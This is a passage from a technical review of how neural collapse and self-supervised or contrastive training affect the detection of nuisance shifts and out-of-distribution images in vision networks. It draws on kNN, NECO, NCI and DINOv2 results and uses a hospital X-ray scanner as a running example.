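The argument from $\rho$ compares the anomaly with the length of the whole feature vector. A kNN score compares it with something else, the distance that a normal image has to its own nearest neighbours. Those neighbours almost always belong to the same class. For two independent feature vectors of one class with covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma_W$, the average squared distance is $2\operatorname{Tr}(\boldsymbol\Sigma_W)$, and a movement $\boldsymbol\delta$ of the new one raises it to

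$$2\operatorname{Tr}(\boldsymbol\Sigma_W) + \lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2.$$

The neighbour distances do not depend on the between-class covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma_B$. In the two-dimensional example, moving the class means from ±10 to ±1,000 raises $\rho$ from about 10,000 to 100 million but changes no neighbour distance. If the score first scales the vectors to length 1, the distances shrink by the same factor for sharp and blurred images, so the ranking does not change.

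In that example, a kNN score detects the blur even before the classes collapse further. With 5,000 training images per class, a sharp image in the middle of its cluster is about 0.05 from its 50th nearest neighbour. A blurred image lies outside the thin strip that the training features occupy, and is nearly 0.4 from its 50th nearest neighbour. The Euclidean distance to the class mean misses the blur because a single point doesn't capture the shape of the cluster, as the neighbours do.

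This advantage fades as the number of directions grows, because a limited training set can't fill a high-dimensional cluster. If a class varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, two of its images have an average squared distance of 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. Choosing the nearest of several thousand neighbours lowers these distances only moderately, so the variation within the class still hides a movement of 0.5 in another direction. Neural collapse reduces that variation, so complete collapse has the opposite effect to the one Peng and colleagues describe. The dangerous case is partial collapse, in which the residual directions have shrunk a great deal but the class directions still contain substantial scatter.

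CIFAR-100 classifiers may well be in that state. They misclassify a sizeable share of test images, which tend to lie between clusters or in the wrong one and so scatter along the class directions. Scoring the residual part separately would then help, as it does on average in the experiments. The large $\rho$ would come from the distance between classes, which increases $\rho$ whether or not the clusters are tight.

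Peng and colleagues also prove that the error of their calibrated score vanishes under neural collapse. They assume that the average score of foreign images exceeds that of normal ones by at least a fixed gap $\Delta$, while the standard deviation $\sigma$ of normal scores goes to zero. With the threshold halfway up the gap, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of normal images flagged to $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, for example 4% if $\sigma = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. But a fixed gap presupposes that the features of foreign images still move when those of training images have collapsed, which is the open question. The proof also doesn't need D-KNN. Subtracting a mean from a single score and dividing by a standard deviation doesn't change how it ranks images, so the same reasoning would make the error of plain kNN vanish too.

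### Corrupted versions of known classes

The digits differ from CIFAR-100 in their classes, but Peng and colleagues also ran a test closer to pure nuisance shift. They took CIFAR-100-C, the counterpart of CIFAR-10-C with a hundred classes, and asked each score to tell corrupted images from clean ones. The classes are the same in both groups. These are AUROC values at the penultimate layer or, for softmax, at the output:

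| Corruption | Softmax | Mahalanobis | kNN | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79.7 | 91.1 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| Shot noise | 78.6 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 93.3 |
| Speckle noise | 78.3 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| Contrast | 70.7 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| Glass blur | 72.6 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Frost | 69.5 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 83.5 |
| Zoom blur | 68.7 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Average | 74.0 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 87.7 |

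The abstract of *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* reports an increase from 79.7% to 94.9% under Gaussian noise, but the lower figure is for the softmax score. Plain kNN, the method that D-KNN modifies, already reaches 93.4%, and separating the subspaces adds 0.9 to 1.8 points, depending on the corruption. This gain is consistent but much smaller than one would expect if collapse had hidden most of the signal.

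The plain kNN column matters more for the question of late layers. The WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 has the higher of the two variance ratios, and its last hidden layer still responds to sensor noise strongly enough for plain kNN, the simplest nearest-neighbour score, to detect the noise in most images. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, kNN also accepts 31.5% of the noisy images and 68.5% of the zoom-blurred ones.

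The softmax column also shows where the features moved. If corruption had changed only the residual part, the classifier's confidence would have stayed the same and the AUROC would be close to 50. The average is 74.0, so many corrupted images moved along the class directions, in line with the accuracy that networks lose on such images. kNN scores a further 12 points higher, which suggests that the features also moved in ways that do not affect the output layer. The corruptions therefore do not fit either 2026 account well, because the residual signal should be suppressed under one and the class directions should look normal under the other.

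### Detectors that rely on collapse

Other researchers treat collapse as an aid to detection. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth property to go with the four of Papyan and colleagues. As training continues, the mean feature vector of foreign images becomes orthogonal to the mean of every known class. They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the foreign images. Their score is the share of a feature vector's length that lies in the first $d$ main directions of the training features,

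$$\text{NECO}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{P}\,f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert}{\lVert f(\mathbf{x}) \rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto those directions. An image with a known class should score close to 1, and a foreign one should score lower.

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the mean of the foreign features scores exactly 0, but they note that individual foreign images need not. For example, two foreign images with features $(3, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ have the mean $(0, 1)$, which is orthogonal to the class axis, but each feature vector has 95% of its length along that axis.

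With ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method detected images of house numbers, which belong to new classes, with an AUROC of 95.9, compared with 92.1 for the maximum softmax probability. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 images as the new classes, it scored 70.3, lower than softmax's 75.4.

NECO's ratio changes much less under a label-preserving shift. A blurred image in the two-dimensional example keeps its class component, so its ratio falls only from about 0.99995 to 0.99875. On its own, the ratio could still rank the images correctly, because it varies so little among sharp images. But for vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest class score. In the example, the class score varies by about 10% among sharp images, which hides a change of a tenth of a percent. Large class components can therefore mask a residual shift when the score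 is multiplied by them.

The tests on corrupted CIFAR-100 images fit this explanation. NECO averaged 75.4 and the largest class score alone averaged 74.8, and the two were less than a point apart on every corruption. Plain kNN was 11 points better.

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, limit their aim explicitly to classes absent from training. They start from the third property of collapse, that class means line up with the output weights, and infer that a normal image's features, measured from the overall mean $\boldsymbol\mu_G$, should point along the weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ of its predicted class. They also expect foreign features to be shorter, since training gives the network no reason to push them out towards a class mean. Their score, NCI, adds up both signs:

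$$\cos\!\big(\mathbf{w}_c,\, f(\mathbf{x}) - \boldsymbol\mu_G\big)\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_c\rVert + \alpha\,\lVert f(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values, and a low total marks an input as foreign. Liu and Qin choose $\alpha$ from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random pixels as stand-ins for foreign inputs. The score doesn't need full collapse to work. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, it separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 94.4, compared with 91.3 for softmax confidence.

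For the blur, the second term can push the score in the wrong direction. With $\mathbf{w}_c$ of length 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the cosine falls by about 0.001, but the extra 0.4 along axis 2 lengthens the feature vector, which raises the second term by 0.004. The blurred image therefore looks slightly more normal than the sharp one. A nuisance that shrinks the features would make the image look less normal.

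NCI also did worse than Mahalanobis distance on each of the eight single-domain datasets, averaging 44.8% against 25.6%. Those foreign images did come from new classes, the case Liu and Qin designed NCI for. In low-rank networks like these, small movements outside the class subspace seem more useful for detecting foreign images than the length and direction of a feature vector within it.

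## What self-supervised and contrastive features keep

Features can collapse onto class means only if training uses labels. Self-supervised learning trains a network on images alone, so the last layers have no small set of class directions to collapse onto. The evidence only partly supports many researchers' expectation that these layers therefore keep more of what changes when a hospital buys a new scanner. Self-supervised training also removes information, and what it removes depends on how the training method alters the images and on what varied among them.

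### Telling every image from every other

Contrastive learning starts from a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping and recolouring. An encoder $E$ computes the features of all $2N$ copies, and a small extra network $H$, the projection head, turns each feature vector into $\mathbf{z} = H(E(\mathbf{x}))$. If copies $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, they form a positive pair, and the loss for copy $i$ is

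$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)/t)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_k)/t)}.$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine between two vectors, and the temperature $t$, often between 0.1 and 0.5, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss, called InfoNCE, in the form that the contrastive method SimCLR made popular. InfoNCE is the cross-entropy loss for a matching task in which the network has to find the other copy of an image among $2N-1$ candidates.

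Suppose the hospital trains on batches of 256 films, half with lung opacity and half with pleural effusion, and the features have collapsed so that each diagnosis is a single point. A classifier trained on the labels would have almost no loss. In the matching task, the other copy of an opacity film ties with 254 copies of other opacity films, so the network gives it a probability of 1/255, and the loss is $\ln 255 \approx 5.5$. Reducing this loss requires features that distinguish one opacity film from another, perhaps by the shape of the rib cage, a pacemaker or the exposure.

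The matching task of finding one copy among 255 candidates requires about 8 bits, while the diagnosis requires only 1. Under Achille and Soatto's bound, if a layer holds 8 bits about a film, up to 7 of them can be about nuisances. With batches of 4,096 images, the matching task requires about 13 bits.

However, the contrastive loss only rewards features that distinguish the training images from one another. If all the hospital's films come from one scanner, the scanner's characteristic grain does not help tell them apart, so the loss does no more than labels to make the network represent it.

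### What the augmentations remove

To make a positive pair similar, the network has to ignore whatever differs between the two copies. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) states that, for contrastive methods, "invariance to these transforms is the only supervisory signal". The paper strengthens the blur in SimCLR's recipe and suggests that this also makes the network less sensitive to high-frequency noise. Features that must agree on a sharp and a blurred copy cannot depend on fine detail, which includes much of the noise in an image. Training with blur may therefore make a noisy sensor harder to detect, even if the recipe never adds noise.

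Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues made the general idea precise in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). In their model, content $\mathbf{c}$ and style $\mathbf{s}$ together generate an image, and augmentation changes $\mathbf{s}$ but leaves $\mathbf{c}$ alone. The encoder $g$ minimises the distance between the features of an image $\mathbf{x}$ and its altered copy $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ while spreading the features out as much as possible:

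$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\mathbf{x}) - g(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\rVert^2 - H(g(\mathbf{x})),$$

where $H(\cdot)$ is the entropy. If the augmentations vary the style richly enough and the features have as many dimensions as the content, the best encoder computes an invertible function of $\mathbf{c}$. It keeps all of the content and none of the style.

Content here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, so strong colour changes make colour part of style, which is a drawback if a later task needs it. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021), Xiao, Wang and colleagues train several output spaces on one shared encoder. One is invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others is invariant to all but one. This encourages the encoder to keep colour, orientation and other properties that a single output space would discard.

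A linear model shows how much of each property survives. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, replace the encoder by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and use a simpler loss, the dot product of negative pairs minus that of positive pairs, plus a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top\rVert_F^2$. If the data have mean zero, the negative pairs average out over a large sample, which leaves

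$$-\operatorname{Tr}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}^\top) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance between the two members of a positive pair. Along a main direction of $\mathbf{C}$ with covariance $c$, a response of strength $s$ contributes $-c s^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^4$, which is lowest at $s^2 = c/\lambda$ if $c$ is positive and at $s = 0$ otherwise. So the network responds to a property only as far as the two members of a pair agree on it.

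The table applies this to four mutually independent properties of the hospital's films. The last column covers training methods that use labels and treat two films with the same diagnosis as a positive pair.

| Property | Variance among training films | Covariance between two copies of one film | Covariance between two films with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape of the rib cage | 4 | 4 | 0 |
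| Exposure, redrawn at random for each copy | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grain type, the same on all films | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features trained without labels keep the shape of the rib cage, which features trained with labels drop. Neither kind keeps the exposure or the grain. If the augmentation recipe only added a small random offset to each film's own exposure, the two copies would still share most of that exposure, and the linear model would keep it.

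Contrastive training can discard random noise that an autoencoder would keep. Ji and colleagues analyse an augmentation that assigns each pixel at random to one of two copies of the image, as a rough model of cropping. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel then has zero covariance between the copies, because no pixel appears in both, while a pattern spread over many pixels shows up in both. An autoencoder with few features keeps the directions with the largest variance. If one faulty pixel flickers with a variance of 9 and the anatomical pattern has a variance of 4, a linear autoencoder with one feature keeps the pixel, while the contrastive model keeps the pattern.

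*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) proves a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU-like units. Its images contain a few meaningful patterns in dense noise whose total magnitude is much larger. The network learns the patterns when the copies are randomly masked, but it learns the noise without augmentation, because both copies then contain the same noise. Two crops of a real image often overlap, and the shared region has the same noise in both, so cropping alone probably removes less noise from the features than these models suggest.

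### Shortcuts and unused dimensions

A network can solve the matching task without representing everything that distinguishes two images. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, while crops of different photographs usually do not. Colour alone can therefore reduce the loss a great deal, which is why SimCLR distorts colours so strongly. Li and colleagues describe a test set that places handwritten digits on randomly chosen pictures of objects. Contrastive methods learned the background object and largely ignored the digit, so for a digit-reading task their features keep the nuisance and lose most of the label information.

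Part of the cause is that a network can leave extra dimensions unused. Appending 150 zeros to each vector in the best 50-dimensional arrangement of feature vectors does not change the loss, which depends only on the dot products between vectors. The gradient for each vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in the batch, which are all zero in the new dimensions, so gradient descent leaves those dimensions at zero. Li and colleagues prove that such arrangements are saddle points or local minima. They also calculate that the lowest possible loss hardly falls beyond about 200 dimensions, so a network can discard a good deal of information and still come close to the optimum. Training does not start from padded vectors, so this explains how features can be lost but does not show how often it happens.

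Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) described a related effect, dimensional collapse, in which the vectors $\mathbf{z}$ of a contrastive network fill only some of the available dimensions. They trace one form of it to augmentation. When augmentations change a feature more than it varies between images, training shrinks the weights for that feature towards zero. Dimensional collapse can leave many more directions than neural collapse, which leaves at most one fewer than the number of classes. With either kind of collapse, the features do not move if a new scanner's grain affects only dimensions to which the network no longer responds.

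As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose adding a second task, reconstructing the input from the features. The reconstruction error rises when the features have lost information, so this task encourages the network to keep colour and lighting even when they do not help reduce the contrastive loss.

### The layer before the projection head

After training, users normally discard the projection head $H$ and keep the encoder's features $E(\mathbf{x})$. The loss only acts on the output of $H$, so the encoder can keep information about the augmentations as long as the head removes it.

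Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tested whether contrastive features keep nuisance information in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR. They added Gaussian noise to the training augmentations, then trained small classifiers to tell noisy images from clean ones. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time using the encoder's features, but only about 60% using the projection head's output (guessing gives 50%). The encoder's features therefore still showed almost perfectly whether an image was noisy, even though training had pushed the network to ignore noise. The classifiers were nonlinear, so the result does not show that a linear probe or a distance score would detect the noise as easily.

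An ordinary classifier has no projection head between its penultimate features and the training loss. Its final layers may do what a projection head does, removing variation that earlier layers still contain. This may help explain why, in the chest X-ray results, the last hidden layer missed pacemakers that slightly earlier points in the network detected.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the leftover information with the notation of the bottleneck theory. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the two copies and $z_1$ the representation of the first. Then

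$$I(v_1; z_1) = I(v_2; z_1) + I(v_1; z_1 \mid v_2).$$

$I(v_2;z_1)$ is the information the representation carries about the other copy, and the contrastive loss rewards it. $I(v_1; z_1 \mid v_2)$ is the information specific to the first copy, such as the exact amount of blur it received. The standard loss does not penalize this information, just as cross-entropy does not penalize $I(z;x)$. Yu and colleagues add such a penalty and report better results in classification and object detection, which suggests that ordinary contrastive features do contain some copy-specific information. A detector for a blurred lens would probably work better without their penalty.

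### Masked prediction and self-distillation

Two other kinds of self-supervised training do not compare images with one another. A masked autoencoder, which He, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides about three quarters of the patches in an image and predicts their pixels from the rest. The colour and lighting of the visible patches help predict the hidden ones, so the loss rewards keeping them. There is no such reward for keeping independent noise, because the visible patches give no information about the noise in the hidden ones, and the best prediction under a squared error is the noise-free average. One common version subtracts each patch's mean brightness from the target and divides by the patch's contrast, which weakens the reward for keeping brightness and contrast.

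In self-distillation, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's own. DINO, the best-known method, turns each output into probabilities over thousands of artificial categories. For copies $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ of one image it minimises

$$-\sum_{k} p^{\text{teacher}}_k(\mathbf{x}) \log p^{\text{student}}_k(\mathbf{x}').$$

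DINO has no negative pairs, so it prevents a trivial constant answer by adjusting the teacher's outputs to use all the categories. The copies differ in crop, colour and blur, so this loss removes the same kinds of nuisance as the contrastive one. DINO's successor, DINOv2, also hides patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them, which encourages it to keep local detail. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images, which are far more varied than the training data of any classifier in the single-domain experiments.

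### Contrastive learning with labels

Supervised contrastive learning uses the same comparison but treats all images of a class as positives. For an anchor image with $P$ positives in the batch, the usual loss is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_p)/t)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_k)/t)}.$$

The fractions for the $P$ positives add up to at most 1, so the loss is at least $\ln P$. It reaches this minimum only when all positives are equally similar to the anchor and every other image is far away. In the X-ray batch, the minimum is $\ln 255 \approx 5.5$, exactly the loss of the fully collapsed features in the matching task. So the collapse that self-supervised training avoids is optimal for supervised contrastive training. Ji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the linear model, where labels improve accuracy on the training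 task but can harm performance on others.

If collapse were what hides shifts from distance scores, supervised contrastive networks should be worse at detection than networks trained with cross-entropy. Peng and colleagues found the opposite on most of their test sets. These are FPR95 values for plain kNN on the penultimate features:

| Training data | Shifted test set | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive |
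|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 31.4 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 40.6 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Resized scenes (LSUN-R) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of seven sets | 30.3 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 11.9 | 15.8 |
| ImageNet | Average of seven sets | 57.1 | 42.7 |

*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* states that contrastive networks often collapse more severely than those trained with cross-entropy, but does not measure this. Its results fit badly with this claim, or at least with the idea that collapse masks the signal. D-KNN, which scores the class and residual directions separately, should help most where masking is worst, but it reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 12.8 points after cross-entropy training and by only 1.4 after supervised contrastive training.

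Tighter clusters are a more likely reason for the improvement, since they bring a normal image closer to its neighbours. Supervised contrastive recipes also usually include stronger augmentation, a projection head and features scaled to length 1, the same scaling the kNN score uses. The table cannot separate these possible causes. It also does not show how either kind of network responds to a nuisance shift, because the test images come from other datasets.

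### Colour

Wen and Li compared the features that the higher layers of a WideResNet learned from supervised and contrastive training on CIFAR-10. Both networks learned object shapes, but the supervised network had many more colour features. This contradicts the simple view that supervised training discards nuisances and contrastive training keeps them.

In this comparison, only the contrastive recipe distorted colours, so the difference may come from the augmentation alone. Wen and Li's other experiments support this explanation. When they trained contrastively with random cropping but without colour distortion, a dense mixture of colour features remained, and adding colour distortion removed much of it. Without any augmentation, the features looked meaningless.

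Features that lose colour do worse on some tasks. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) replaces the usual colour distortion with realistic changes in the colour of the light. Combining its features with those of a network trained with the usual distortion raised accuracy by up to 9% on T1K+, a collection of coloured textures. Combining two networks that were both trained with the usual distortion gained much less, so the two training methods must have produced features with different information.

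DINOv2 features keep a good deal of colour information, although DINO-style training distorts colours. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from ten options, and tested them on kinds of object not seen in training. At its best layer, a medium-sized DINOv2 reached 77.0% on colour photographs and 48.6% on greyscale versions, while always guessing the most common colour would give about 14%. The 28-point gap must come from visible colour in the features. The greyscale accuracy shows that the network also associates an object's shape and texture with its typical colour.

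Chen and colleagues did not compare matched networks trained with and without labels, and object colour is often relevant to the label. Their result therefore does not show how well DINOv2 represents a slight tint from a new camera.

### Cameras and compression

The most direct evidence on nuisances comes from Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They trained linear probes on the final features of 47 frozen networks to identify an image's JPEG compression (six levels), sharpening (three levels), resizing (three amounts) and interpolation (four methods). People often can't see these changes, and they hardly ever affect the label.

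Image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match photographs with their captions, kept the most. In the best cases, probes on their features reached more than 80% on compression, sharpening and resizing. Many networks trained on labels also did well, particularly ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. The self-supervised networks (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3) generally kept the least.

Testing whether features encode the camera is harder, because photographers use different cameras for different subjects. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid 95% of each photograph, leaving only a thin border, and trained probes to predict which of nine manufacturers made the camera. Chance accuracy is 11%. All the image-text models exceeded 20% and some exceeded 30%, but no self-supervised model exceeded 30%. The gaps between the groups were smaller than for image processing, and a self-supervised model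 was the best at predicting some camera settings.

They also checked, on unmasked photographs, how often the ten nearest neighbours of an image came from the same kind of camera (smartphone or not):

| Network | Trained on | Neighbours from the same kind of camera |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images and captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3 | Images alone | 58.3% |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 57.1% |
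| DINOv2 | Images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT | Labels | 53.1% |

If both kinds of camera are equally common, chance gives about 50%. Results for networks trained on images alone overlap with results for those trained on labels, so whether a network was trained on labels predicts its result poorly. But the CLIP figure shows how strongly a camera can affect late features. In another test, which used pairs of photographs of the same scene, a network that almost always found the matching photograph could fall below 85% when the other candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query. This sensitivity would be useful for detecting nuisance shift.

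Ramos and colleagues suspect that self-supervised networks keep so little because they are trained with strong augmentation, and found that adding augmentations to an image-text model reduced these traces. But augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt networks are usually also trained with distorted colours and blended images, yet they were among the most sensitive. The 47 networks also differ in architecture, training data and image resolution, and a study of already trained models cannot separate the effects of these differences.

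### Noise, fog and blur

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) trained SimCLR, a self-supervised method, and a supervised network on CIFAR-10 with the same augmentations, then measured their accuracy on increasingly corrupted images. Under fog and frost, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall by half, from about 80% to 40%. In plots of the features, the class clusters of VICReg, another self-supervised method, broke up under strong corruption, while those of the supervised network remained separate.

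Labels thus seem to make the class directions more stable under corruptions that were not in the training recipe. A contrastive network can use any stable property of an image to match copies of it, and fog disturbs many of these properties. Training with labels lets a network concentrate on the properties that separate the ten classes, which may survive fog better. This fits the expectation that self-supervised features respond more strongly to nuisance shift.

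This does not show that a distance score would detect the fog more easily. The foggy images may overlap with the clusters of other classes, and the supervised features may have moved a long way in residual directions. Comparing kNN scores for foggy and clean images on both networks would test this.

### Other domains and unseen classes

*Beyond the Class Subspace* reports the strongest figures for self-supervised features. On its single-domain benchmarks, frozen DINOv2 features had an FPR95 of 1.09% for images from entirely different domains, while its ResNet-50 classifiers averaged 25.6% even with the Mahalanobis score. But for unseen classes from the same domain, such as a type of tissue absent from the training set, DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 81.21%. The paper uses these features to teach a classifier trained with labels, so that one network can detect both kinds of image.

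Both figures follow if DINOv2 has learned what separates the broad kinds of image in its varied training set. All tissue slides would then lie in one region, far from digits, scenes and everyday objects. A new type of tissue would fall in the same region, and the distance score would accept it. DINOv2 features do separate classes, since a linear classifier on them recognises the thousand classes of ImageNet with more than 80% accuracy. *Beyond the Class Subspace* therefore goes too far when it attributes the second result to self-supervised features having no class-discriminative structure. An unweighted distance may instead give the directions that separate classes little importance compared with all the other ways in which tissue slides vary.

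The 1.09% figure is limited evidence about the effect of labels, because DINOv2 differs from the ResNet-50 classifiers in architecture and training data as well as objective. Its training images varied widely in domain, and in the linear model above, this variation alone favors keeping the domain when a network is trained without labels. That effect would not be expected in a contrastive network trained only on colon tissue. A fairer control would be a large transformer trained with labels on equally varied images.

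We also learn little from the test about slides from a new microscope. These still look like tissue, so they may well fall in the same region as normal slides, as new types of tissue do. Digits and landscapes are much easier to tell apart from normal slides than slides with a different stain or contrast are.

### Changes with depth

If labels caused late layers to lose nuisance information, networks trained without labels should lose less of it or none. *Layer by Layer* (2025), a study mainly of language models, also measured one vision transformer trained on labels and three trained without them (BEiT, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder). Invariance rose steadily with depth in all four, so this increase does not seem to require labels. The study measured how little the features change when an augmentation alters the image, which covers the usual crops and colour changes but not an unfamiliar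 scanner.

The last layer of self-supervised and contrastive networks is usually a reasonable choice for detecting foreign images. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in CLIP, DINOv2, MoCo v3, a masked autoencoder and transformers trained on labels, among others. The normal images came from ImageNet, and the foreign ones came from sets of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. Most networks performed best at the final layer, with isolated exceptions, such as a lower FPR95 at the third layer of DINOv2.

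Two choices in this experiment favour the final layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored each layer by passing its features through the network's output stage, which was trained on the final layer's features. An early layer may contain the information in a form that this stage cannot use. They also used confidence scores. In the chest X-ray and tunnel experiments, which used distance scores and linear probes, the layers just before the last often did better.

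Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP the most, gave moderate gains for MoCo v3 and the masked autoencoder, and changed little for transformers trained on labels. Choosing the layers with the proposed method lowered the average FPR95 of one version of CLIP from 42.3% to 30.7%. Most of this gain came from texture images, where FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on one set of scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. CLIP's intermediate layers therefore seem to add information about surface texture that the final layer uses less, although texture photographs also differ from ImageNet in what they show.

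## Experiments that change one suspected cause

Comparing trained networks rarely shows what caused a difference between them, because they usually differ in several ways. Changing one part of the training and keeping the rest fixed gives better evidence, provided that the change doesn't also alter something else.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier with one such change and measures how well it can detect films from the new scanner using the penultimate layer. Neural collapse could make these films harder to detect if it removes the scanner's effect, or easier if it only tightens the clusters of normal films.

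| Explanation | Change in training | Detection of the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance built up layer by layer | More layers, or training films with varied contrast | Worse, especially for changes in contrast |
| Information bottleneck | A reward for keeping more information about each film | Better |
| Neural collapse removes the scanner's effect | Weaker collapse | Better |
| Neural collapse only tightens the clusters | Weaker collapse | Worse |

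Unlike the tests of invertible networks, the experiments in this section include unfamiliar images. Most of these images belong to new classes, so the experiments test the table's predictions only indirectly.

### More classes, larger images and augmentation

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how far the tunnel effect depends on the training data and the architecture. They trained 64 networks (VGGs, ResNets and vision transformers) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, which contains a hundred of ImageNet's classes. They then trained linear probes on every layer to recognise the classes of eight other datasets, such as flowers, birds and aircraft. If $a_m$ is the probe accuracy at the best layer and $a_p$ the accuracy at the penultimate layer, the share retained is

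$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

A network whose best layer reaches 60% and whose penultimate layer reaches 45% retains 75%. Comparing matched pairs of networks gave these averages:

| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps from VGGs for small images | 64.9% | 84.4% |

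Harun and colleagues separated the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images by dividing 10,000 training images among 10, 50 or 100 classes. The tunnel weakened greatly as the number of classes rose. We would expect this from neural collapse, because the means of more classes span more directions. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had a relatively small effect.

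Image resolution had a less consistent effect. In a 17-layer VGG, accuracy on the other datasets began to fall at layer 9 when the training images were 32 pixels wide, and at layer 13 when they were 224 pixels wide. Across all matched pairs, the larger images gave only a small gain in retained accuracy, and 64-pixel images gave no detectable gain over the smallest ones.

Each of these changes affects more than collapse. Ten classes with a thousand photographs each cover fewer subjects than a hundred classes with a hundred each, and larger images contain details that small ones lack. The experiments show that compression depends strongly on the training data, but not what would happen if compression changed while the data stayed the same.

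With augmentation, the late layers kept more of what the other datasets needed, even though crops and flips train a network to ignore framing. This is compatible with the invariance explanation, because a layer can lose the framing of a photograph and keep its shapes and textures. The probes had to recognise new classes, not detect whether an image had been cropped, so they do not test whether augmentation hides the nuisance it varies. The effect of depth fits the layer-by-layer account better, although it too concerns new classes.

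Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average and only four retained 95% or more. Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. Among eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, most had no tunnel, but two ResNet-50s, one trained with labels and one without, had weak tunnels. Much of the evidence on collapse comes from small networks trained on CIFAR, so it probably overstates the compression in larger networks. The hospital's classifier may still resemble those small networks, because it has only two classes.

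Harun and colleagues also repeated the tunnel swap of Masarczyk and colleagues, using a ResNet-18 trained on two halves of ImageNet-100. With small images, joining the first extractor to the second tunnel cut accuracy on the first fifty classes from 64.0% to 37.6%. The swap had not reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. So on the harder task, the late layers learned something specific to their classes and did more than compress.

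### An entropy reward and a frozen projector

A more direct test is to change the collapse itself and keep the training images the same. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) weakened collapse in the main network, which they call the encoder, and strengthened it in a small projector between the encoder and the output layer.

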